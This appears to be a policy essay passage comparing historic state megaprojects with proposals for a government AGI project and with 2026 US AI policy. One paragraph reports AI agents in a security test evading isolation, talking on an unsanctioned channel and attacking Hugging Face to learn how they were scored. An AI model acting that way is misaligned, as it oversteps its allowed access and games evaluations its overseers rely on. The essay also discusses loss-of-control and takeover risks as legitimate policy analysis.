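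Workers in Florida joined the core stage for Artemis III to its boosters in late October (Fairley, 2026, *Artemis III SLS Core Stage Joins Boosters at Kennedy*). The flight is planned for 2027, but NASA has not set a firm date (Wall, 2026, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*). SpaceX and Blue Origin are both developing landers. NASA will wait for tests before choosing between them (CBS News, 2026, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*).

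In a prepared speech that month, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, rejected programs "too big to fail, too costly to succeed" and promised not to compromise designs to please "the lobby of suppliers" (reprinted in Cowing (2026), *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*). But the main suppliers have kept much of their work. Isaacman discussed the overhaul with Boeing; Lockheed Martin, which builds Orion; and United Launch Alliance, which builds the SLS's current upper stage and its replacement. The canceled or paused parts had never flown, whereas the SLS and Orion had been flying since 2022.

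Congress has protected the program too. For fiscal year 2026, the White House proposed cutting NASA's budget by nearly 25%, the largest percentage cut ever proposed for the agency, according to The Planetary Society's *NASA's disastrous 2026 budget proposal in seven charts*. The White House also wanted to retire the SLS and Orion after Artemis III. Congress instead set aside $4.1 billion in July 2025 for the rockets to fly the two missions after that, and it later rejected the wider cuts. For fiscal year 2027, Senate appropriators have recommended $24.9 billion for NASA (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*).

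The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* justifies the funding partly by citing the race with China to the Moon. Isaacman thinks China could have the means to land astronauts within three years. The rivalry is real, so Artemis is more than a way to keep contractors busy, although the rivalry also gives them a very good argument for the funding.

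NASA has survived without growing. The Senate's figure is roughly a third of one percent of federal spending and, after inflation, less than half of what NASA spent in 1966. About one in five employees left in 2025. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) counts about 14,000 civil servants, the fewest since before Kennedy's 1961 speech to Congress. He expects Artemis to cost about $105 billion by its first landing, compared with $290 billion for Apollo in the same dollars. For most of its history, Artemis received about the same amount each year, whatever problems its engineers faced. A flat budget is better suited to providing steady work than to meeting a deadline.

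### Three other endings

The $2 billion Manhattan Project shrank even faster than Apollo. Between September 1945 and the end of 1946, its monthly spending averaged about a quarter of the wartime peak. The Army closed the thermal diffusion plant at Oak Ridge within weeks of Japan's surrender. At the end of 1946 it shut most of the electromagnetic plant, because gaseous diffusion had proved cheaper. Radiation was damaging the oldest reactor at Hanford, so the Army shut it down to keep it in reserve.

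General Groves tried to hold the weapons program together after the war, but many of the best scientists wanted to return to their universities, and Congress took until the summer of 1946 to decide who should control atomic energy. In April 1947 the chairman of the new Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that the country had no bomb ready to use. But nobody had decided to give up nuclear weapons, and the Commission inherited the laboratories, plants and contractors that it would expand after the Soviet test of 1949.

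The two experimental B-70 bombers, which could fly at three times the speed of sound, cost the government about $1.5 billion. The plane's defenders included the House committee that had challenged Kennedy over it, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force, and the manufacturer, North American Aviation. Eisenhower and Kennedy both thought missiles could do the job more cheaply, and Soviet antiaircraft missiles were making high-altitude flight more dangerous.

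North American did well anyway. It built the Apollo spacecraft, and its successor company won the contracts for the B-1 bomber in 1970 and the Shuttle orbiter in 1972. President Carter canceled production of the B-1 in 1977, but demand for a new bomber persisted after this second cancellation. President Reagan revived the B-1 in 1981, and the Air Force bought 100.

The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, would have had a 54-mile underground ring. Congress canceled it in October 1993, after the federal government and Texas had spent about $2 billion and workers had dug roughly 14 miles of tunnel. Particle physicists, the Department of Energy and the Texas delegation defended it. But the estimated cost had grown from $4.4 billion to about $11 billion, and foreign governments had contributed very little. Other states lost interest once Texas won the site, and some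 physicists in other fields thought the machine would take money from their work.

In June 1993 the House had voted 280 to 150 to end the collider, one day after saving the space station by a single vote. The station was also over budget, but it had foreign partners, and its contractors and NASA centers were spread across many states. The collider's laboratory had no other project, so it closed and most of its roughly 2,000 employees lost their jobs. American particle physicists continued working at Fermilab, near Chicago, and later joined the European accelerator at Geneva.

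### When a large project can be stopped

The money already spent on these projects did not save any of them from cancellation. Whether anyone depended on the product mattered more. No bomber crews were waiting for the B-70, and no scientists were using the collider yet. Some scientists wanted more Apollo flights, but they protested after NASA's leaders had already chosen the Shuttle.

A foreign rival can reverse a program's decline. The Soviet bomb test revived the American weapons program in 1949, and competition with China now helps Artemis, but supporters of the Superconducting Super Collider had to ask for money after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Opponents also do better when they want the same money for something else, because someone who merely thinks a project is wasteful has less reason to keep fighting it. The collider, for example, had to compete for funds while Congress was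 trying to reduce the deficit.

Ending a mission is easier when the people running it have somewhere else to go. The Los Alamos scientists had universities, and NASA's managers had the Shuttle. A successor project isn't essential, since the collider was cancelled even though its staff had no such alternative. But offering one can create a commitment that lasts for decades. Nixon avoided a fight over human spaceflight by approving the Shuttle, and NASA is still flying with Shuttle engines in 2026.

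## Proposals for a state-led AGI project

People who want the government to build AGI still use the Manhattan Project and Apollo as models. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 and is free to ignore its advice. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, including Aaron Friedberg, who had argued that Americans' suspicion of state power kept the United States from becoming a garrison state. The vote covered 32 recommendations at once, so it doesn't show what he thought of the AGI proposal.

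Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a government AGI project in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consulting firm Gladstone AI spent a year studying how to run one and published the results as *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). These writers expect superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person, soon after AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025) argued in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that Apollo was the better model.

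| | Commission | Aschenbrenner | Harris and Harris | Chessen and Martell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Not stated | Probably a joint venture of AI labs, cloud companies and the government | Public-private partnership under the Department of Energy | Not stated |
| Money | Congress, through multiyear contracts | Trillions of dollars, with Congress involved | Investors for AI development; Congress for security, control and oversight | Federal government |
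| Staff | AI, cloud and data center companies | Merged labs, with a few hundred core researchers | Existing AI labs | Government, companies, states and civil society |
| Security | Not stated | Secure site, extreme vetting and constant monitoring | Remote data centers, vetted contractors and operations against foreign spies | Joint work by government and companies |
| Oversight | Left to the executive branch | Government chain of command, with Senate-confirmed officials | Several people to approve major decisions; protected whistleblowers | Civilian and public |

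### First place in the queue

The commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked for a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the federal system for defense orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before orders with a lower rating or none.

The policy analyst Dean Ball explains in *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, on Hyperdimensional, that the top priority rating would put the government first in line for Nvidia's chips, computing time in American data centers, and electrical transformers. It would not let officials seize anything. The commission wanted this rating from the start, whereas the Manhattan Project had to wait until July 1944 for a general rating of AA-1.

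A rating changes who gets the chips without producing any more of them. If a factory makes 100 chips a month and the government takes 60, everyone else shares the remaining 40. Other parts of society would then go short, which would meet the harder half of Mumford's test of mass mobilization.

When Axios (2025) asked what the project would involve, Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, said it would have to use contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan Project and Apollo had with industry. He added that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". But the government owned the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge and the bombs made with their material. Choosing to use contracts settles less than Kuiken suggested, because an AI contract could leave the company owning the finished model.

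Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI, and he replied that he would rather the United States had it than China. His reply didn't address whether either country could control it.

### A forecast and its record so far

Aschenbrenner mainly claimed that a government project would happen, whether or not it was a good idea. He compared AI to Covid in early 2020, when officials seemed not to notice the danger at first, but Congress then spent more than 10% of GDP on the response. He expected alarming demonstrations of AI to produce a similar change of mood, and he expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.

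He did not think this required outright nationalization. The labs might "voluntarily" merge, and their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's. He also expected private companies to sell civilian versions later, as Boeing had built the 707 airliner using what it learned from its bombers.

Aschenbrenner wanted the government involved partly because he feared that models would be stolen. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. He doubted that a startup could protect them from Chinese intelligence. He also thought that no CEO should command something comparable to the nuclear arsenal, and that elected governments had courts, laws and military traditions to restrain such power.

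*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) weakens that last argument. The American president can order a nuclear launch alone, so the nuclear chain of command gives one person enormous power. Gibbons sees a similar danger in company heads who decide when to release a powerful model. Moving AGI into the government would change which person holds that power, and the courts might act too slowly to matter in an emergency.

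Aschenbrenner wanted allies to share in the project. His model was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill secretly pooled their atomic work and promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind's researchers, and Japan and South Korea parts of the chip industry. Other countries could share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

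*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes an institution, supported by its member states, that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The members would enforce a ban on anyone else developing it. This would remove the race between members, but the plan depends on China joining or being unable to compete.

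*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a check of his forecasts up to May 2026, found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track. His political forecasts had done much worse. The labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the democracies had not formed a coalition. The deadline for the project itself is still a year or two away, but he may have underestimated how much private companies could do without money from Congress.

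### Gladstone's public-private project

The Harrises interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They favored the Department of Energy as the supervising agency, because it had experience with supercomputers, energy, secure sites and nonproliferation. Most of the specialists they asked, including some inside the government, thought officials would run the daily work badly. The department would therefore oversee security, control and the chain of command while the labs built the AI.

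They also divide the funding between investors and Congress. Investors would keep paying for more capable AI and receive profits from any model the project could safely sell. Congress would pay for the work that investors neglect, preferably with "no-year" money, which doesn't expire at the end of a fiscal year. This seems more realistic than asking Congress to fund the whole project, but it would give investors an interest in the project's continued growth.

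The project could not be kept secret as Oak Ridge was. Everyone the Harrises consulted agreed that the electricity use of one huge computing site would reveal it, and intelligence specialists thought the links between several smaller sites would be too vulnerable. The Harrises therefore expected China to speed up its own work and try to sabotage the American project. They wanted the United States to disrupt Chinese AI development from the first day. Many of the details are blacked out in their published report.

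Under the Harrises' plan, overseers would talk directly to the technical researchers, including those who disagreed with their managers, rather than rely on the project's leaders for information. This would be a better channel than Szilard and his colleagues had, since their petition was passed through General Groves. The Harrises also wanted the project to be able to stop if spies got in, if control looked too difficult, or if the oversight itself was failing, although someone with the authority to stop it would still have to listen.

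### Apollo as the model

Chessen, a former diplomat at RAND, and Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, objected to the secrecy of the Manhattan Project model. They argued that people adopt technology they trust, and that nuclear power lost the public's trust partly because of its association with the bomb. They also thought a race to build the biggest data centers and power plants would favor China, which is very good at building infrastructure.

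Their alternative was a civilian program that would spread AI through the economy. It could help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices advise farmers. It would also fund safety research, energy, shared data, and technical approaches that companies neglect. American diplomats would try to keep competition with China from escalating.

Much of this sounds useful, but it is closer to James Webb's broad idea of leadership in space than to Apollo, because it has no equivalent of a Moon landing to mark the end of the program.

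### Arguments against having a project

Dean Ball complained that the commission had hardly explained its proposal. As far as he could tell, the term AGI appeared nowhere else in the report of nearly 800 pages, although one chapter dealt with AI competition in detail. In the version he quoted, AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds", but the executive summary now reads "surpass". He suspected that someone had inserted the idea to test the public's reaction.

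His practical questions are still good. He asked who would lead the project, who would choose between the labs' technical approaches if they merged, whether their many foreign employees could take part, and whether the military would let the public use the result. He also asked whether AGI would need data centers costing $100 billion, a doubt that looks weaker now that companies are spending far more than that each year.

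Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the goal itself. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) called an AGI race "a suicide race". He reasoned that an AI better than people at every kind of thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself. He argued that nobody knows how to control such a system and that competitors would have no time to learn how. He wanted the government to develop "Tool AI" for science, industry and defense instead.

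If he is right, private companies should not be racing to build AGI either. A state project would add to the danger if it sped up the work or made it harder to stop, but it could reduce the danger if it replaced several competing labs and gave someone the power to slow the work down. The commission's wording suggests the project would speed up the work, since its stated purpose is to race.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang focused on how China would respond to a US AGI project. They doubted that a rival would wait while the United States tried to gain overwhelming power. The rival might sabotage the project and, if that failed, attack the data centers.

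The Harrises accepted much of this but replied that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke the same reaction. That is partly right, but China can treat a company as a business, which is harder with a declared national project that carries out its own sabotage. Their evidence that China was already racing included a Chinese plan to invest a trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, which they valued at $275 billion, though it was about $137 billion at market exchange rates. They used a higher conversion because many things cost less in China, but that makes little sense for imported chips.

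Others oppose government control on more general grounds. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that people demand central management of every powerful new technology for much the same reasons. The pattern is real, but it doesn't settle whether governments should control AI, because few people would want private companies to own nuclear weapons.

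### What exists in late 2026

The United States has no declared program to build AGI. The closest effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered on November 24, 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but Genesis applies AI to scientific research. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) says the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science.

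Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that in July 2026 federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to 278 Genesis projects, chosen from over 5,000 applications. That averages about $18 million per project, so Genesis looks more like a large research grant program than a single machine. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House now describes Genesis as an "SI-for-Science initiative" and declares that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence", but Genesis is still a set of research projects rather than a program to build superintelligence.

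The government has gained more influence over AI companies by other means. In June 2026, Trump issued an order asking leading developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests before release, according to The Statesman's *Why the US government could soon own stock*. The government could have access for up to 30 days beforehand. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

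That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The purpose was to keep the technology from foreign nationals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Americans lost access too, perhaps because a company with a popular AI service cannot easily check every user's nationality. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and the models returned the next day. OpenAI had meanwhile delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request.

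Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. That seems fair, since a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best models for almost three weeks has good reason to agree to a voluntary request.

In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and wanted a small team to coordinate any further work with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on December 5, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. This recalls physicists' 1940 agreement to withhold papers on uranium, but no law covers all cryptography research the way the "restricted data" rule covers atomic weapons.

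### Owning shares in the labs

Some politicians and companies want the government to own part of the AI labs without running an AGI project itself. OpenAI has discussed giving the government a 5% stake and proposed that other AI companies do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the talks were "very preliminary" in July and warned that a stake would give officials an interest in whether a model was released. The government already holds 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, according to Tom's Hardware.

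Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. A regulator who could lower the value of the government's stake by delaying a product would face a conflict of interest. General Groves never had this conflict because the Manhattan Project did not sell shares.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger share. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock (Fortune, 2026). The Statesman names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and reports that the fund holding the stock would give ordinary Americans voting rights, board seats and eventually dividends. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year, which would cost about $340 billion annually, or nearly 5% of the fund. But a half share worth $7 trillion implies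 companies worth $14 trillion, so the estimate probably includes other firms or substantial future growth.

*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for nationalizing the AI companies outright. Ackerman objects to their close ties to the security agencies, which makes his plan very different from Aschenbrenner's, although both would end private control.

### Private spending is already larger

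In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas considered how to tell when AGI is close enough that an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build it. They assumed, reasonably at the time, that such an effort would be too large for private companies. Private spending on AI has since exceeded spending on both historical projects, even as a share of the economy.

The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4% of GDP at their peaks, or about $100 billion today. Chessen and Martell use the same percentage as though it applied every year. The percentage fits the peak years well, but 0.4% of a $32 trillion economy is nearly $130 billion rather than $100 billion.

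For the private figures, the Harrises cited a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. Early in 2026, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year. Alphabet expected $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Using the midpoints of those two ranges, the three companies' total is about $505 billion.

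| Spending | Amount | US economy that year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $0.94 billion | $224 billion | 0.42% |
| Apollo, fiscal year 1966 | $3.0 billion | $813 billion | 0.37% |
| Largest cloud companies, 2025 forecast | $300 billion | $31 trillion | 1.0% |
| Amazon alone, 2026 plan | $200 billion | $32 trillion | 0.6% |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, 2026 plans | $505 billion | $32 trillion | 1.6% |
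| Genesis Mission commitments, July 2026 | $5 billion | $32 trillion | 0.02% |

As a share of the economy, the three companies' planned spending is almost four times the Manhattan Project's peak. This comparison somewhat overstates their effort, because the spending includes foreign data centers, ordinary cloud services and, in Amazon's case, warehouses, and because the companies compete and so build some of the same things three times over. But if only half of the $505 billion went to AI in the United States, it would still be 0.8% of the economy, or about twice the Manhattan Project's peak.

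The government could match this spending, since 1.6% of GDP is about half of what it spends on defense. But cost alone no longer justifies a state project. Its supporters have to show that companies can't protect their models, won't spend enough on controlling them, or shouldn't have so much power. The government would also have to bargain with companies that already own the data centers and have investors to repay, whereas DuPont built Hanford with government money.

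## Could an AGI project be captured by its own momentum?

A state AGI project would be captured by its own momentum if money, jobs and reputations kept it going whether or not the original reasons for it still held. In the weapons and space programs, secrecy, fear of a rival, shifting purposes, dependent contractors and scattered responsibility made stopping harder. An AGI project would probably have most of these problems. Because private companies already build the technology and sell it to the public, some of them would be milder and others worse.

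### What secrecy could still hide

Nobody could hide an AGI project from Congress the way Groves hid the Manhattan Project, since its data centers would use too much electricity to go unnoticed. Outsiders can also test any AI model that a company sells, whereas no physicist outside the government could examine a bomb.

But outsiders can't test models that a developer keeps to itself, and they don't always know the rules for vetting the models it releases. In August 2026 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies about its voluntary framework for vetting models before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials had no plans to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about this. Preventing developers from training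 models to pass the exact test questions is a valid reason for secrecy, but probably not the main one here, since the big companies that the government wants to test already know the details.

A declared state project could classify much more. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* calls the original project a warning about what happens when nationalist rivalry replaces open inquiry. Some secrecy would still make sense, because a thief could use a model's weights directly. But the government could guard the weights and publish its test results on the model's behavior. The Atomic Energy Commission failed to make this kind of distinction when it hid the plutonium injections.

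### A race with a real rival

The American bomb project began as a race against Germany, which decided not to build a bomb, and the missile gap of 1960 turned out to be in America's favor. The Soviet Union made a similar mistake about biological weapons. The United States renounced them in 1969, but Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating. Partly for that reason, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

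American AI companies do have Chinese competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Americans are more likely to be wrong about what China's government wants, or about how much a lead of a few months would matter. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarizes a RAND strategy paper that leaves open whether any country could gain a decisive lead and whether rivals could agree on restraint. RAND therefore recommends paying now for ways to observe foreign AI work and verify agreements. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

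Racing can look sensible to a government even if it thinks its rival probably isn't racing. Suppose, for illustration, that a government would suffer 100 units of harm if it slowed down while its rival raced, 50 if both raced, 20 from needless danger if it raced alone, and none if neither raced. If it sees a 40% chance that its rival is racing, it would expect 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32 units of harm from racing and 0.4 × 100 = 40 from slowing down, so it would race. The rival would then have good reason to race too.

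If the government could learn whether its rival was racing before it decided, it would race only if the rival was, for an expected loss of 0.4 × 50 = 20. Good intelligence could therefore reduce the expected loss by up to 12, more than half the loss from a needless race.

In 2026, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down calls for closer work with China on AI safety. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of an arms race makes any restraint on AI companies look unpatriotic, like an attempt to block Apollo. This can be true even when the rival is real, because a company can cite China to defend practices that have little to do with China.

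### No explosion and no landing

After the first atomic test, everyone on the Manhattan Project knew that it had succeeded. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, contrast this with AGI, because researchers don't agree on how they would recognize it. Some of their other contrasts, made in 2019, have aged badly. For example, they thought that no AI program came near the Manhattan Project's budget and that worries about AI could hardly produce the same urgency.

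The lack of a clear endpoint still matters a great deal. NASA stopped asking for Apollo money once it could say that it had met the program's objectives. An AGI project's sponsors could always say that the real goal was further off. Official language has already shifted that way. In 2024 a congressional commission wanted a race to AGI, and by September 2026 the White House was signing an accord on "Super Intelligence". These are different bodies, so no single project changed its purpose, but the goal moved without any agreement that AGI had arrived.

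People can still define milestones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses two: an AI that fully automates AI research, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Congress could require by law that a project stop for review when it reaches a similar milestone.

An AGI project might be harder to stop at its official goal than Apollo was. Landing on the Moon did little to help build a rocket for Mars, but an AI that automated AI research would help build its own successor. The project would therefore become much more powerful just as it reached that goal.

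### A product with customers

The historian Adam Tooze thinks the biggest difference between the AI boom and the Manhattan Project is economic. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market, which implies that stopping the AI boom might. In his Financial Times column on the same subject, he writes that the main figures in AI are businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest, rather than scientists, soldiers or officials.

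Conflicts of interest also affected the nuclear programs. Tooze's column cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to contractors, who tried to keep Washington alarmed. Those contractors depended on government purchases, but AI companies have private customers and investors, so Congress couldn't end their work by refusing to fund it, as it ended the collider.

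However, a halt to developing more powerful models would not close the companies, because they could keep selling the models they already have. Investors who had paid for growth would still lose money, and chipmakers would lose orders. The risk of a crash is therefore a better argument for slowing down early and gradually, before more people's savings depend on the boom, than for never slowing down.

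Towns would probably matter less to an AGI project's momentum than Richland did to Hanford's, because a large data center needs thousands of builders but relatively few people to run it. Shareholders and suppliers, who are found in every state, might matter more.

Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which began privately, grew piecemeal and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The grid is a better comparison than the bomb for AI's commercial side. But it isn't a reassuring one when it comes to momentum, an idea Thomas Hughes developed largely by studying electric power.

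### Workers who would not quit

Managers of the earlier projects needed their workers, so they had to listen to them at least a little. DuPont paid train fares to keep builders at Hanford, and the weapons program languished after 1945 partly because scientists went back to their universities. AGI could remove this check on managers by doing the work itself.

Mumford expected something like this in 1964, but he had little evidence for it then. Even a guided missile has to be designed by engineers, who can resign. AGI would be a much stronger example because, by definition, it could do the engineers' jobs too.

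The poison factory from the discussion of shared responsibility shows how much this could change. It needed 1,000 of its 1,050 workers, so 51 resignations could close it. If machines did enough of the work that 100 people could run the factory, 951 would have to resign. The owner might instead cut the staff to 105, and then any six of them could close it, but the owner would carefully choose people who were unlikely to resign.

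AI researchers still have this kind of power for now. Lifland quotes Amodei as saying that AI can't yet build its successors without people but may be able to soon. Szilard's petition had 70 signatures, while more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on ways to slow automated AI development.

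Mumford also assumed that the machines would follow instructions. That same month, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Automation can therefore bring back the weakness that Mumford thought it would remove. Disobedient agents may also do more harm than workers who object, since those workers usually just leave.

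Automation would also spread responsibility more thinly. If an automated decision causes harm, the people who trained the software, approved it and ran it can each blame somebody else. Companies also release some AI models to the public, which no one did with the atomic bomb, and Gibbons adds that much of the harm from AI may come later, when a stranger misuses a released model.

The heads of AI companies talk about the dangers in public, so ignorance is a weaker excuse for their researchers than it was for Hanford's pipe fitters. It could become a good excuse again if a state ran the project and compartmentalized the work.

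### One project or several

Part of the case for a single project is that fewer developers means fewer chances for one to lose control of a dangerous AI. If three developers each have an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With one developer it is 10%, as long as merging the projects doesn't make that developer more reckless. The advantage shrinks if the three developers use similar methods, because they would then tend to fail together.

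In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) see two main advantages in an American national project. One authority could impose safeguards everywhere and keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other outsiders. They compare the project's risks with those of three alternatives and still think it would be unacceptably dangerous.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful rule |
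|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals deter each other with sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Countries build the means to halt AI, then halt it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These are judgments rather than measurements, and Barnett and Scher work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt. Still, they prefer a national project to lightly regulated companies only on the risk of misuse. They don't expect it to reduce the risk of losing control, which worries them most.

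Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that merging Western developers into one project would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and the government could regulate separate companies instead. Competition also has some benefits, because it gives companies a reason to examine each other's products and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

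The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling America's computing power could lengthen its lead and leave more time for a pause later. But a merged project might be slower and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own developers or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

A single AGI project could also be either easier or harder to secure than several smaller ones. It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would also attract more serious attacks, possibly before its defenses were ready. A very large project could even have more people and buildings to protect than several small ones combined.

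Forethought worries most about concentrated power. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would also be close to the president. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and it could ban the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But competition wouldn't enforce these rules, and a project with enough power might ignore them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that if progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI would determine what happened next, including whether it gave any power back.

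Controls on nuclear weapons suggest one modest remedy. Gibbons notes that some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first. A similar rule could stop an official or chief executive from deciding alone to train or release a dangerous model.

Forethought concludes that centralization is probably bad overall, though it is very unsure. That seems right, mainly because of its point about pausing. The best argument for a single project is that it could slow down without losing to a domestic competitor. But if the government had created the project to beat China, slowing down would be politically harder, even with a comfortable lead, and so the ability to do it would be worth much less.

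### Slowing down without nationalization

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

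He called the delay "very substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. They thought their model slightly underestimated the effect.

Both descriptions can be right. A six-week delay could make a company lose its place in the market, even if its other research continues and makes up most of the lost time. Lifland estimates that each week of delay postpones the danger by less than half a day. But postponement wasn't the main purpose. If Anthropic used the time to make its weights harder to steal, that would help however little the delay postponed the danger.

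Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause because he thinks it is infeasible and doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Instead, he wants a law that slows development. One of his proposals would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

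Lifland thinks these waits would do more than the training delay because they would apply to one model after another. He estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up through the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All of these are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which would probably require an agreement with China.

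OpenAI also wants to pace development. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Tooze's column notes that such calls provoke suspicion because regulation could also protect the leading companies from competitors. Amodei hopes that responsible companies will start a "race to the top" by setting an example, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also races to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same.

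The government has asked for less than the companies proposed. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

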